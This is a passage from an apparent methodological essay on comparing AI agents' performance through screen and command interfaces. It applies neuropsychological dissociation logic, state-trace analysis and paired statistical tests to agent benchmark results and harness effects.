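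Γ(h) = Γ(h′) and S(h) ∩ S(h′) = ∅.

The first condition means that the agent observes the same thing after h and h′, so it must choose its action with the same probabilities in both cases. The second means that no action is safe in both. If p is the probability that the agent chooses an action that is safe after h, and q the probability that it chooses one that is safe after h′, then p + q ≤ 1. The agent therefore cannot be certain of acting safely in both cases, and if they are equally common, it will act safely at most half the time on average. A better model may guess more accurately which case is more likely, but it cannot guarantee a safe action in both.

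The limit applies only if the interface gives the agent no way to find out whether the report was submitted. If A had a command that lists submitted reports, running it would be safe in both cases, so the sets would overlap. If the agent ignored that command and submitted the report again, the mistake would be the agent's own. For each failed run, the tester should therefore check whether some available action would have been right in every state consistent with what the agent had observed.

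An interface can remove the ambiguity by revealing which state holds. It can also make one action safe in both states, for instance by giving each report a number and ignoring a second submission with the same number. *Callability Is Not Operability* tested interfaces with such protections on models from three families in a set of experiments called AFT-Bench. The protections reduced duplicate effects by 56.9 percentage points and unsafe changes by 50.0. Since only the interface varied, the original errors depended at least partly on it.

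### Screens against commands

*OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compares agents working through a screen with agents working through commands, although the two conditions are not matched in several ways. The researchers selected 343 desktop tasks that agents could do through either interface, and used the same programs to check the final state of each application. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 73.0% of the tasks through the screen and 67.2% through commands.

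In the command runs, the model worked inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and could write Python scripts and change files directly, while in the screen runs it received screenshots and used a mouse and keyboard. The harness, the available information and the possible actions all changed together, and any of them could account for the 5.8 points, so the result doesn't show that the model is better at using screens. Wei and colleagues ran the experiment to show that their checks worked for both kinds of agent and to compare speed, and it is better suited to those purposes. The command agent took 141 seconds per task, and the screen agent took 622.

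Zhou and colleagues drew their tasks from this collection but told the command agents to make changes only through ready-made commands. The two studies used different sets of tasks, so their scores are not directly comparable. Still, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 42 points lower in Zhou and colleagues' study than in OpenComputer when it used commands, and 24 points lower when it used the screen. The larger drop with commands suggests that much of the model's success with them in OpenComputer came from writing its own code.

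In Zhou and colleagues' main result, the best screen agent completed 59.1% of the tasks and the best command agent completed 48.2%. But the screen agent used GPT-5.4 and the command agent used GPT-5.5, so the 10.9-point difference doesn't isolate the effect of the interface on any one model. The harness differed too, since the command agents ran inside Codex or Claude Code.

The ready-made commands could reliably produce only 37.6% of the results that the checking programs looked for. The researchers had GPT-5.5 read the checking programs, add or repair commands until they could produce all of those results, and update the documentation. The command agent then completed 69.3% of the tasks, 10.2 percentage points more than the best screen agent.

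This repair leaked information about the test. The agent apparently never saw the checking programs, but its new commands were shaped to cover the results those programs checked and to save them in a form the programs could read. The documentation listed the same commands, which narrowed the agent's choices toward those that would count as success. Nobody redesigned the applications' screens in the same way. Zhou and colleagues did give the screen agent step-by-step instructions for 176 tasks, but its success rate rose only from 59.7% to 60.2%, a gain of about one task.

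Zhou and colleagues therefore treat 69.3% as an upper bound. The 21.1-point rise is good evidence that missing or faulty commands, rather than GPT-5.5's reasoning, caused many of the original failures, but not that commands are better than screens or that the repaired commands would work as well on new tasks. To test the second claim, researchers could repair the commands using one set of tasks and measure success on another.

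After the repair, the command agent still scored 35.3% on web tasks, against 88.2% for the best screen agent. Missing commands no longer explain the failures, because the available commands could by then produce every result that the programs checked. The agent may have had trouble choosing or combining them.

### Comparisons with a shared harness or shared operations

Guan and colleagues kept the harness the same and varied how agents saw a web page and selected elements on it. Their 2,910 tasks covered 97 kinds of page element. In one condition, the agent received a screenshot and a text outline of the page, and clicked an element by giving its identifier. In another, the screenshot had numbered boxes around the elements, and the agent gave a number. In a third, the agent received a plain screenshot and had to give the coordinates of each click. Most models found this condition the hardest.

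| Model | Text outline | Numbered boxes | Plain screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 83.1% | 78.5% | 48.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.5% | 77.0% | 83.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.6% | 87.1% | 85.4% |

GPT-5 mini scored 34.2 points lower with the plain screenshot than with the outline. Adding numbered boxes to the screenshot recovered 29.6 of those points, but this doesn't clearly point to a failure of vision, because the boxes both show what the agent can click and let it click by number. Without them, GPT-5 mini may not find the right element, or it may find it and give the wrong coordinates. Testing it with numbered boxes while still requiring coordinates would help to separate these explanations.

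GPT-5.4 did best overall with the plain screenshot, but which format scored higher depended on how cluttered the page was. On uncluttered pages, it scored 86.1% with the screenshot and 81.6% with the outline. On moderately cluttered pages, it scored 72.6% with the screenshot and 82.3% with the outline. A tester who used only one kind of page would have drawn the wrong general conclusion.

Guan and colleagues also ran the tasks through Browser-Use, a separate agent program with access to the page's code. GPT-5 mini scored 87.0% with Browser-Use, but the researchers do not treat this score as directly comparable. Browser-Use could perform up to four actions per step, so the 20-step limit allowed up to 80 actions instead of 20. It also could not reproduce some real dragging movements. On drag-and-drop tasks, the six models averaged 29.7% through Browser-Use and 72.1% with the text outline.

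Shi and colleagues also set the same limits for both of their interfaces. Their 2,004 pairs of runs came from six models attempting 334 tasks in ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments. Neither interface was easier in general. Scores were higher with commands in 10 of the 18 combinations of model and environment, and with MCP in the other eight. The largest gap was the one already described, for Qwen3-14B on ALFWorld. DeepSeek-v4-Flash, one of the strongest models in the study, never showed a gap of more than four points.

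Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, also found small gaps. They built software that let agents navigate buildings and mark objects in 3D scans and videos. An agent could operate it through a screen or through an application programming interface (API), which let it call the same operations in text. The model and task inputs were the same for both:

| Task | API | Screen |
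|---|---|---|
| Navigating a building | 83.9 | 85.2 |
| Navigating with a guide's help | 67.4 | 63.4 |
| Marking parts of objects in a 3D scan | 26.7 | 28.1 |
| Marking objects in a video | 95.8 | 94.6 |

No gap was larger than four points, while GPT-5.4's gap between the screen and commands in the 440-task benchmark was 34.8 points. Shared operations probably explain part of this difference, because an agent could not fail on the screen or the API for lack of an operation that the other had. The tasks and models also differed, and Aggarwal and Welleck designed their screens for agents, whereas programs such as Audacity have screens designed for people.

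### Why the harness has to be known

Changing other parts of the harness can shift scores as much as many changes of interface do. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu et al., 2026) collects examples from programming benchmarks. On SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, a gap of 9.5 points. The six leading models in the standard harness were only 4.9 points apart.

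They also ran an experiment with three models, three harnesses and 100 programming tasks, with two runs of each combination. The minimal harness did not compress the agent's context or retry failed tool calls. The improved harness did both. The full harness also checked the agent's work and could return to an earlier state after an error. The average success rates were:

| Model | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness |
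|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Changing the harness moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13.0 points, while changing the model within a harness moved the score by 2.5 to 5.0. The researchers calculate that the harness caused 7.8 times as much variance as the model, but this ratio depends on their choice of models with similar scores on a public ranking and harnesses that ranged from minimal to elaborate.

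They also count six cases of two models swapping ranks between harnesses. Three of these depend on a lead of half a percentage point, or one success in 200 attempts. The large effect of the harness is more convincing than the changes in rank.

If the company ran model A's screen tests in the minimal harness and its command tests in the full one, a 13-point gap could appear even if the interface made no difference. Zhang and colleagues recommend using one specified harness throughout or testing at least two models in at least two harnesses. Someone comparing interfaces can adapt the second design by running both interfaces in two harnesses. If the gap appears in only one harness, the interface alone does not explain it.

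In either case, they want testers to publish a "harness card". This would describe the agent's tools, error messages and permissions, the limits on each run, how the harness manages context and retries, which checks it applies, and what it logs.

These details matter even when both interfaces use the same harness, because a single rule can affect them differently. The harness that Aggarwal and Welleck used removes the ten oldest screenshots once the context contains twenty, but keeps the text. An agent that works from screenshots therefore loses part of its record, while one that works from text keeps all of it. A reader unaware of this rule could mistake the effect of the missing screenshots for poor memory in the agent.

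### Familiarity from training

Two interfaces can match on every point in the tester's table and still differ in how much the model has trained on each. Model A's training data may include millions of terminal commands but few accounting screens, and changing the interfaces' content cannot make up for the missing training. Computational equivalence in Larkin and Simon's sense depends on the reader, because the reader's skills affect how easy each interface is to use.

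The harness can also be more familiar to one model than to another. Zhang and colleagues cite a case in which a harness tuned for one model gave a lower score with a different one. Guan and colleagues warn that their own results may underestimate some models, because they ran the GPT models through a general chat interface instead of OpenAI's computer-use tools, and their screenshots did not show the mouse cursor.

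Aggarwal and Welleck attribute much of agents' recent progress in using screens to training. Two years ago, they write, agents struggled to click precisely and often relied on numbered boxes or a separate model to find their targets. Developers then trained models on large collections of screenshots labeled with the positions of buttons and other elements, and on practice tasks in real software. Their explanation is plausible, but this history isn't a controlled experiment, since the models also improved in other ways.

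Training a model to operate screens is not enough by itself either. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small model trained specifically for this, passed only 12.6% of Guan and colleagues' tasks, even in its own harness.

A tester can look for signs of unfamiliarity by giving the agent a few worked examples for each interface. If the gap shrinks, lack of practice is a likely explanation, though the examples may also have supplied missing information. If the gap doesn't shrink, lack of practice may still be the cause, because a few examples may not be enough. Warrington and Shallice could compare KF with healthy people who had also spent their lives hearing and reading digits. Model A has no such comparison group unless its developer trains copies of it with different amounts of practice on each interface.

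## Ruling out differences in difficulty and resources

The same step limit can be more restrictive on one interface than on another. Deleting a video from the Android phone took seven steps through the screen and three through commands. In a further set of 45 phone tasks, Gu and colleagues allowed every agent 50 steps, which would be enough for seven such deletions through the screen or sixteen through commands. An agent that runs out of steps will do worse through the screen even if it sees, remembers and plans well.

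A resource is any limited quantity on which performance depends. Testers can set some resources, such as steps, tokens and context length. Others are internal to the model, such as its capacity to keep track of several items at once. If two tasks use the same resource and the first needs more of it, a shortage will hurt the first task more. Shallice called this result a resource artifact, because a single component can produce it even though it looks like evidence of separate components.

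Shallice analyzed such cases with performance/resource curves, which plot the score on a task against the amount of resource available. As Davies explains, the analysis assumes that damage to a component reduces its resource, and that performance never improves as the resource shrinks, so each curve rises or stays level from left to right. Curves for different tasks can still have very different shapes.

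### One resource, opposite preferences

A hypothetical system has one component, whose resource level r runs from 0 to 100. Its score on Task II is r. Its score on Task I is 2r − 30 when r is between 15 and 65, zero below that range and 100 above it. Task I could be a job that earns credit only when it is complete, so a small loss of resource doesn't affect the score but a larger one lowers it sharply. Task II could give partial credit for each item.

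| Resource level | Task I | Task II |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 90 | 60 |
| 20 | 10 | 20 |

The system does better on Task I than on Task II at level 60, but the curves cross at level 30, and by level 20 it does better on Task II. Two patients at levels 60 and 20 would therefore form a double dissociation, even though they differ only in how much they have of one resource. The patient at level 20 does worse on both tasks than the patient at level 60, which is a warning sign that the dissociation may come from this difference in resources.

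Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, calls this a weak double dissociation and reports that simulated damage to neural networks produces it rather easily. Teuber's definition is stricter because it requires each patient to perform normally on one task. Davies points out that this doesn't fully solve the problem. If the normal range for Task II starts at 80, a patient who scores 79 counts as impaired and one who scores 81 does not, though the two may hardly differ.

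### What a crossover excludes

A single resource cannot explain the crossover between models A and B, for the same reason that a single scale of ability cannot. If both scores rose with the resource, A would have to have both more and less of it than B.

If B had instead filed 40 reports through the screen and 30 through commands, A would still have done better with commands than with the screen, and B the reverse. But A would have beaten B on both, with 46 reports through the screen and 82 through commands. A single resource could then explain all four scores, if A had more of it and the score for commands rose more steeply with it than the score for the screen.

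Ashby and Bamber (2022) prove a general version of this result in *State trace analysis*. If no two systems change order between the tasks, a single resource can always reproduce the scores. The proof gives each system a resource level equal to the sum of its two scores. In the altered example, the levels are 128 for A and 70 for B, and A does better on both interfaces. With B's real scores, the levels are 128 and 122, but A has the lower screen score, so the method fails.

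A single resource could almost explain the results of the three models that Zhou and colleagues ran through both interfaces. GPT-5.4 beat Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 10 points through the screen and lost to it by 0.9 points through commands. The order changes, but 0.9 points is only about four tasks out of 440, so a statistical test would have to show that the reversal was more than chance.

The argument from a crossover also requires both scores to rise with the resource. This is a safe assumption for brain tissue, but a doubtful one for some settings of an agent. *SceneActBench* provides an example. *SceneActBench* (2026) tests agents that build and animate 3D scenes, and it includes GPT-5.4 at medium and high reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts:

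| Reasoning effort | Arranging objects | Reconstructing motion from a video |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 72.7 | 68.5 |
| High | 84.1 | 46.7 |

Each reasoning setting beats the other on one task, although the model's weights are the same and nothing else changed. The motion task had only ten scenes, and each setting ran once per scene, so chance may account for some of the drop. Even if the drop is real, the table does not show that the two tasks use different components, because more reasoning may help with one task and hinder the other.

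Other studies find that more reasoning can lower scores. In *Brief Is Better* (2026), a model had to choose the right function and arguments for each of 200 requests. It got 44% right with no reasoning, 64% with 32 tokens of reasoning and 58% with 64. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar rise and fall for a web agent at much larger budgets. Its success rate was about 24% with 256 thinking tokens, 32.5% with 8,192 and 26% with 16,384.

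Kadlec and van Rooij, in *Beyond Existence*, show how such a curve can arise even if every part of a system behaves simply. Suppose a score is the sum of two processes, p₁ + p₂, so that improving either one raises it. But suppose also that the second gets worse as the first improves, with p₂ = −p₁². The score is then

t = p₁ − p₁²,

which rises until p₁ reaches 0.5 and then falls. For an agent, p₁ could be the benefit of thinking longer and p₂ the cost in steps that it no longer has time to take.

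### What a crossover leaves open

Davies's two modules, M1 and M2, which both tasks use in different amounts, can still produce a crossover. Suppose that filing an expense report depends on reading images, v, and writing exact text, w. Both interfaces need both skills, because the receipts are scans and every form needs exact entries, but the screen relies more on v and commands rely more on w:

screen = 0.75v + 0.25w

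commands = 0.25v + 0.75w

Solving these equations for models A and B gives:

| Model | v (reading images) | w (writing exact text) | Screen | Commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 28 | 100 | 46 | 82 |
| B | 79 | 43 | 70 | 52 |

The equations reproduce the crossover exactly. Davies calls this a case of complementary resource artifacts, because each component produces one half of the pattern.

Two wholly separate components would fit the scores equally well, with one setting the screen score (46 for A and 70 for B) and the other setting the score for commands. A change to the model might distinguish this account from the shared one. If an engineer improved A's reading of images from 28 to 68, then under the shared account its screen score would rise from 46 to 76 and its score for commands from 82 to 92. If the components were separate, the score for commands would stay at 82.

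### A third model and the state-trace plot

Differences in training could also produce the crossover between A and B. If a larger share of terminal sessions in training raised the score for commands and lowered the score for the screen, the crossover could arise just because A had a larger share than B.

Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, proposed a test that can exclude such trade-offs. They argued that a single process can produce both single and double dissociations, and that researchers should look instead for a reversed association, a non-monotonic relation between two scores that rises in some places and falls in others.

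Suppose the company tests a third model, C, which files 75 reports through the screen and 88 through commands. In order of screen score, the results are:

| Model | Screen | Commands | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 46 | 82 | |
| B | 70 | 52 | Screen rises, commands fall |
| C | 75 | 88 | Both rise |

A state-trace plot of the three models puts the screen score on one axis and the command score on the other. The line from A to B slopes down and the line from B to C slopes up, so the models show a reversed association. A trade-off in training cannot explain C, which scores higher than A and B on both interfaces.

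The reasoning holds for any single quantity p, as long as each score moves in only one direction as p grows. A plot of one score against the other can then only slope up if both scores move in the same direction, or only slope down if they move in opposite directions. A reversed association, where the plot slopes both up and down, therefore rules out a single quantity. It requires weaker assumptions than a crossover, which rules out a single quantity only if both scores move in the same direction.

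The points on a state-trace plot can also be different kinds of task for the same model. In Zhou and colleagues' results, GPT-5.4 had these pass rates:

| Kind of task | Screen | Commands |
|---|---|---|
| CAD and 3D | 46.9% | 61.2% |
| Audio | 73.5% | 20.4% |
| Game development | 84.2% | 89.5% |

From the first row to the second, the screen score rises and the command score falls. From the second to the third, both rise. If harder tasks lower both scores, differences in difficulty alone don't explain the first change. Something else must also affect the scores, but it may be outside the model. The unreliable Audacity commands alone would lower the command score for audio without affecting the screen score.

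#### What the plot can count

Ashby and Bamber accept the state-trace plot as the best available method for finding how many quantities vary between conditions, but object to two common ways of using it.

One is to assume that scores must move in a single direction. They give an example from a theory of how people sort objects into categories. A person divides a fixed amount of attention between two features, such as size and color. If only size matters for a task, performance improves as more attention goes to size. If both matter equally, performance is best with an even split and gets worse on either side. Plotting the score on one task against the score on the other gives a curve that rises and then falls, although only the division of attention has changed.

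Model C could be a case of this kind. If practice with screens also helps somewhat with commands, and vice versa, a model trained on a balanced mix might beat two more specialized models on both interfaces. Three points cannot rule this out, because a bent curve can pass through any three points. Ashby and Bamber recommend checking whether a larger number of points fall on one curve, bent or not, or spread over an area, because only a spread requires a second quantity to explain it.

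Their other objection is to counting systems. In their terms, a model has a single system if changing any of its parameters changes performance on both tasks or on neither. They prove that such a model can reproduce almost any state-trace plot, and the construction is simple. For each point, let θ₁ be the sum of the two scores and θ₂ the screen score minus the score for commands. Then

screen = (θ₁ + θ₂) / 2 and commands = (θ₁ − θ₂) / 2.

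θ₁ and θ₂ are 128 and −36 for A, 122 and 18 for B, and 163 and −13 for C. θ₁ could be general ability and θ₂ a leaning toward the screen. Changing either one changes both scores, so this counts as a single system. The exceptions are plots with an exactly horizontal or vertical stretch, where only one score changes. Few experiments could distinguish no change in the other score from a very small one.

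The company can conclude that its three models probably differ in at least two ways, but not that either difference corresponds to a component.

### Comparing whole curves

Neuropsychologists cannot directly measure how much of a resource a patient has left. Allen and Cocchini address this with the performance/performance curve, which combines two performance/resource curves into one graph of observable scores. With agents, a tester can often do better by setting the resource, running the same tasks at several levels of it, and plotting each performance/resource curve.

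Suppose that model A's scores of 46 and 82 came from runs with a limit of 30 steps per report. The company repeats the tests at other limits. Two of the possible results are:

| Step limit | Commands | Screen, if it only needs twice as many steps | Screen, if steps are not the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 46 | 12 | 40 |
| 30 | 82 | 46 | 46 |
| 60 | 86 | 82 | 47 |
| 120 | 87 | 86 | 47 |

At 30 steps, both possibilities give the same 36-point gap. In the third column, the screen score at any limit equals the command score at half that limit. The step limit causes this gap, which nearly disappears at 120 steps. In the last column, extra steps barely help, so the company has to look for another cause.

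*Programmatic Search Agents* (Qian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how testing at a single budget can mislead. The researchers ran Qwen3.8-Flash with two search interfaces on the same 128 questions, with limits of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 decisions. One interface let the model send queries to a fixed search program, which chose the passages to return. The other let it write short programs that could also filter, rank and reuse earlier results.

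With 10 decisions, the query agent answered 50 questions correctly and the program-writing agent answered 45, a difference that could easily be luck. From 20 decisions on, the program-writing agent was ahead, and from 30 on it had a much larger lead of 15 to 17 questions. A tester who used only the lowest limit might have concluded that the model was bad at writing search programs.

The query agent never scored higher than it did with 10 decisions, so a shortage of decisions does not explain its lower scores at the higher limits. Another experiment by Qian and colleagues suggests a cause outside the model. Using a different model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, they found that 42.7% of the useful passages available to the search program never reached the agent. When they replayed some searches that had returned no useful passage and swapped in one from a page the program had already retrieved, success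 rose by 16.7 percentage points.

A sweep is more informative if the tester also records why runs fail. *EpiBench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-turn research tasks, allowed 5, 10 or 15 tool calls. Success rose and failures from hitting the limit fell sharply between 5 and 10 calls, but neither changed much between 10 and 15. The researchers conclude that most remaining failures came from problems such as failing to connect pieces of evidence or to reuse what the agent had already found.

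#### Tokens and long tasks

Token limits often have to be very large before performance levels off. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that about 8% of a set of cybersecurity tasks needed a budget of at least 10 million tokens. Agents needed more tokens for tasks that would take a skilled person longer, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for a one-hour task. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. If those tasks also need the most planning, the agent will seem to have a problem with planning.

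Extra tokens do not always help. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, every model's score leveled off within its usual budget. AISI suggests that larger budgets help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code.

*Agent in a Bottle* (2026) separates failures caused by a token limit from other failures more directly. Its agents had to process large workloads with at most 5 million tokens. Some improved substantially when the researchers let them continue past the limit. But in 39 of the 60 original runs, the agent had stopped by choice. One concluded that its workload of millions of items contained only 49 and finished with nearly 4.95 million tokens left, so more tokens could not have fixed its mistake.

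Leaving out the runs that hit the token limit changes what a score measures. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026) compares models on mathematics problems with a limit of 4,096 tokens. GPT-OSS 20B led on the full set, with 71.0%, but Qwen-3 32B led with 86.7% on the problems that all the models finished within the limit. The full-set score measures how well a model works within the limit. The score on the finished problems comes closer to measuring what a model can do with enough tokens, but only on those problems, which are probably easier than average.

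### When one setting changes several resources

A sweep isolates the effect of one resource only if the others stay the same, and in agents they often don't. *Beyond Sequential Interaction* (2026) reduced the number of recent screenshots in Claude Sonnet 4.6's context from ten to three. On 51 tasks, its success rate fell from 35.3% to 33.3%, a difference of one task. But its average number of steps rose from 67.1 to 78.0, and its total token use from 1.64 million to 1.76 million, because it had to look at the screen again more often. Under a tight step limit, the same loss of memory could have caused many more failures, and a tester might have attributed them to slow planning.

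None of Gu and colleagues' own screen agents succeeded more than 11% of the time on tasks that spanned several phone apps. The researchers suspect a memory problem, because seeing only one screenshot per step may have made it hard for the agents to keep track of information across apps. Varying the number of screenshots would test this. If memory is the bottleneck, additional screenshots should help most on these multi-app tasks.

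Reasoning effort is especially hard to treat as one resource, because raising it can mean more thought per action, more actions or both. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) found that on τ²-bench, higher effort led agents to produce more tokens in about the same number of turns. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, they also took more turns.

The benefit of a larger reasoning budget also differs between models. *Claw-Eval* (2026) ran two models on 161 tasks at low, medium and high reasoning budgets. GPT-5.4 scored 57.8%, 61.5% and 60.2%. Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 32.3% at the low budget to 55.9% at the high one, which cut GPT-5.4's lead from 25.5 points to 4.3. At the high budget, Gemini also made twice as many tool calls, and the largest context in its runs was four times as long. Its gain could have come from the extra reasoning, the extra tool calls or the longer context.

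*CLASHarness* (2026) illustrates why a tester has to vary each model's effort instead of only comparing different models. Across ten models, those that used more reasoning tokens tended to pass fewer tests, with a correlation of −0.70. But when the researchers raised each model's effort from low to high, five improved, four did not change and only Gemini 3.5 Flash got worse, falling from 13.5% to 3.0%. It got caught in repetitive reasoning and hit the 20-step limit in 91.9% of the rounds it failed. Repeating the test with a higher step limit would show whether the extra reasoning was harmful in itself or only because it used up the steps.

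Very large token budgets can also require changes to the harness. The runs in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) had budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens, far more than the models could hold in context, so the harness replaced earlier turns with a summary whenever the context passed 130,000 tokens. An agent with a larger budget can therefore work longer, but it also relies more on summaries of its earlier work. If its score levels off, the cause may be the summaries rather than a limit on its reasoning.

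For models A and B, the company can combine budget sweeps with the state-trace plot. If A needs only twice as many steps when it works through the screen, its points at the four step limits are (12, 46), (46, 82), (82, 86) and (86, 87), with the screen score first. B's point is (70, 52). On a curve through A's points, a screen score of 70 corresponds to a command score between 82 and 86, far above B's 52. Changing the step limit would therefore not make A perform like B, even though more steps would nearly close the gap between A's own two scores.

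## Testing whether the difference in scores is reliable

Suppose the company considers an agent fit for use if it files at least 75 of 100 reports correctly. A model that files 77 correctly through commands and 73 through the screen passes with commands and fails with the screen, but the difference is only four reports. If every filing were an independent trial, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −8 to 16 points. Intervals calculated this way contain the true value 95% of the time. Because this one includes negative values, the model might even be slightly better through the screen.

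Neuropsychologists' conventional criteria for a dissociation have the same weakness, because they require only that one score be impaired and the other normal. *Evaluation of Criteria for Classical Dissociations in Single-Case Studies* (2005) reports that these criteria very often wrongly indicated a dissociation in simulated patients with equal deficits on both tasks.

### Comparing results report by report

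Model A's scores of 46 and 82 are much further apart. Because A filed the same 100 reports through both interfaces, the company can compare the results one report at a time:

| | Screen correct | Screen wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Commands correct | 42 | 40 |
| Commands wrong | 4 | 14 |

The 56 reports with the same result both ways don't favor either interface. The other 44 split 40 to 4. If the interfaces were equally good for A, each of these 44 reports would be like a coin flip, and a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 59 million tries. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, includes a similar test that repeatedly reverses the direction of each difference at random to find out how large a gap chance alone produces.

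To calculate an interval for the gap, let dᵢ be 1 if A filed report i correctly only through commands, −1 if only through the screen, and 0 otherwise. The average is d̄ = (40 − 4)/100 = 0.36, and its standard error is

SE = √[Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² / (n(n − 1))] = √(31.04 / 9,900) = 0.056.

The 95% interval is 0.36 ± 1.96 × 0.056, or about 25 to 47 points.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends this paired method because it removes the variation caused by some questions being harder than others. The method helps most when the two sets of results are strongly correlated. The correlation between A's two sets is only 0.22, so an analysis that ignored the pairs would give almost the same interval, 24 to 48.

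### Repeated runs, related tasks and many comparisons

An agent can also get different results when it repeats a task through the same interface. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents in business software, includes an expense reimbursement task that each model tried three times. Qwen scored 0.80 on one run and 0.10 on another. Gemini scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70. If those two Qwen runs had used different interfaces, a tester might have blamed the interface for the 0.70 difference.

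Averages over many tasks vary less from run to run, but they still vary. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified from three models in two harnesses. A score based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on which run they used. Some variation remained even at temperature 0, the setting that makes a model's output most predictable. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports their calculation that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 runs and detecting a 1-point improvement takes about 36.

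An agent's average score can stay steady while its results on single tasks vary. *AgentLens* (2026) describes five runs of one coding agent whose overall quality score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale. Of the 32 test cases, the agent passed 15 every time and failed one every time, but its results on the other 16 changed from run to run. An engineer should therefore be wary of picking one of the 40 reports that A filed only through commands and explaining why A failed to file it through the screen, because A might succeed on the next try.

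If the company ran every report five times through each interface, it would have 500 pairs of runs but still only 100 reports. It should average the five differences for each report and calculate the interval from the 100 averages. If half the variance in A's differences comes from chance variation between runs, the extra runs would reduce the margin of error from 11 points to about 8.5. Treating the 500 pairs as independent would give a margin of 4.9 points, which is much too small.

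Some reports may also resemble each other. If the receipts came from 20 hotels, five from each, one hotel's faint print could spoil all five of its reports on the screen. When the differences within each group of m reports have a correlation of ρ, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). With five reports per hotel and ρ = 0.3, A's interval widens to about 20 to 52 points. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) compares two ways to correct for this. One calculates the correlations within groups directly from the results. The other fits a model that assumes the same correlation in every group, which is less accurate if some hotels' receipts are nearly identical and others' vary.

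Breaking results down by application or type of task also makes false positives more likely. If an agent has no real gap in any of 18 applications, testing each one at the 5% level still gives a 60% chance of at least one "significant" gap. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each gap would have to be significant at the 0.28% level. A less strict, sequential version applies that threshold only to the strongest result, then divides the 5% by 17 for the next strongest, and so on until one fails. *Some supplementary methods for the analysis of the RBANS* offers this version to clinicians who compare a patient's scores across a battery of tests.

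A crossover needs no such correction if the company planned the comparison in advance, because every part of the pattern has to hold, not just one. Model B beat A by 24 reports through the screen (interval about 11 to 37), and A beat B by 30 through commands (about 18 to 42). B's gap of 18 reports between the two interfaces is the least certain part (about 5 to 31).

The reversal between GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Zhou and colleagues' study fails this test. Sonnet led by only about four tasks when the models worked through commands. Even if it had passed every task that GPT-5.4 passed and four more, all four would favor the same model by chance one time in eight.

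### Ceilings and the choice of scale

Two more invented models, D and E, both do worse through the screen:

| Model | Commands | Screen | Fall in points | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 95% | 90% | 5 | From 19 to 9 |
| E | 60% | 41.5% | 18.5 | From 1.5 to 0.71 |

E's fall is almost four times as large in percentage points, but the screen divides both models' odds of success by 2.11, so both fall by 0.75 on the log-odds scale, ln(p/(1 − p)). E therefore seems to have a special problem with the screen only when the fall is measured in percentage points. Statisticians call it an interaction when the effect of one factor, such as the interface, depends on another, such as the model, so there is an interaction here in percentage points but not in log-odds.

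The difference in points could be a ceiling effect. When a model passes nearly every task, few tasks are close to the limit of its ability. A small loss of ability therefore causes fewer new failures than it would in a model with many borderline tasks. The company could make the comparison fairer by adding harder reports that bring D's score down toward the middle of the range.

Ceilings are one case of a broader problem, which is that equal differences on one scale can be unequal on another. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, illustrate it with a drive of 100 km. Speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, while speeding up from 60 to 70 km/h saves only about 14. The same problem affects test scores, because researchers usually want to measure an underlying ability and rarely know how it translates into percentage points.

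Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, described a memory experiment in which the rate of correct answers fell faster in one condition than in the other. He considered four curves that could relate the quality of stored information to that rate. Under two of them, information was also lost faster in the condition where the rate fell faster. Under the third, information was lost equally fast in both conditions, and under the fourth, it was lost more slowly in that condition. The scores alone could not determine which curve was right.

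A crossover survives any such change of scale. Rescaling can stretch or shrink a difference, but it can't change which of two scores is higher as long as better performance still gets a higher number. B therefore stays ahead of A through the screen, and A stays ahead of B through commands. This holds even if the two interfaces need different scales. (The crossover also rules out a single shared resource that raises both scores.)

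Loftus adds that researchers can interpret some other interactions if they know the general shape of the curve. Doing this for agents would require a tested theory of how ability produces passes. Without such a theory, a tester who finds a gap like the one between D and E should at least check whether it remains when the scores are converted to log-odds. *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, by Rohrer and Arslan, includes pass/fail outcomes and scales with ceilings among the cases where interactions can appear or disappear this way.

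### Whether the gap is unusual

A's gap can be real without being unique to A. In Zhou and colleagues' study, for example, GPT-5.4's 34.8-point gap is much less striking because the two Claude models had gaps of 31.6 and 23.9 points in the same direction.

The psychologist John Crawford and the statistician Paul Garthwaite proposed a criterion for patients that deals with this. Besides being impaired on one task and normal on the other, the patient must have a difference between the two scores that is unusual compared with the differences in healthy controls. In the simulations described earlier, this additional requirement brought the rate of false dissociations down to an acceptable level. When both scores are in the same units, a simple form of the test is

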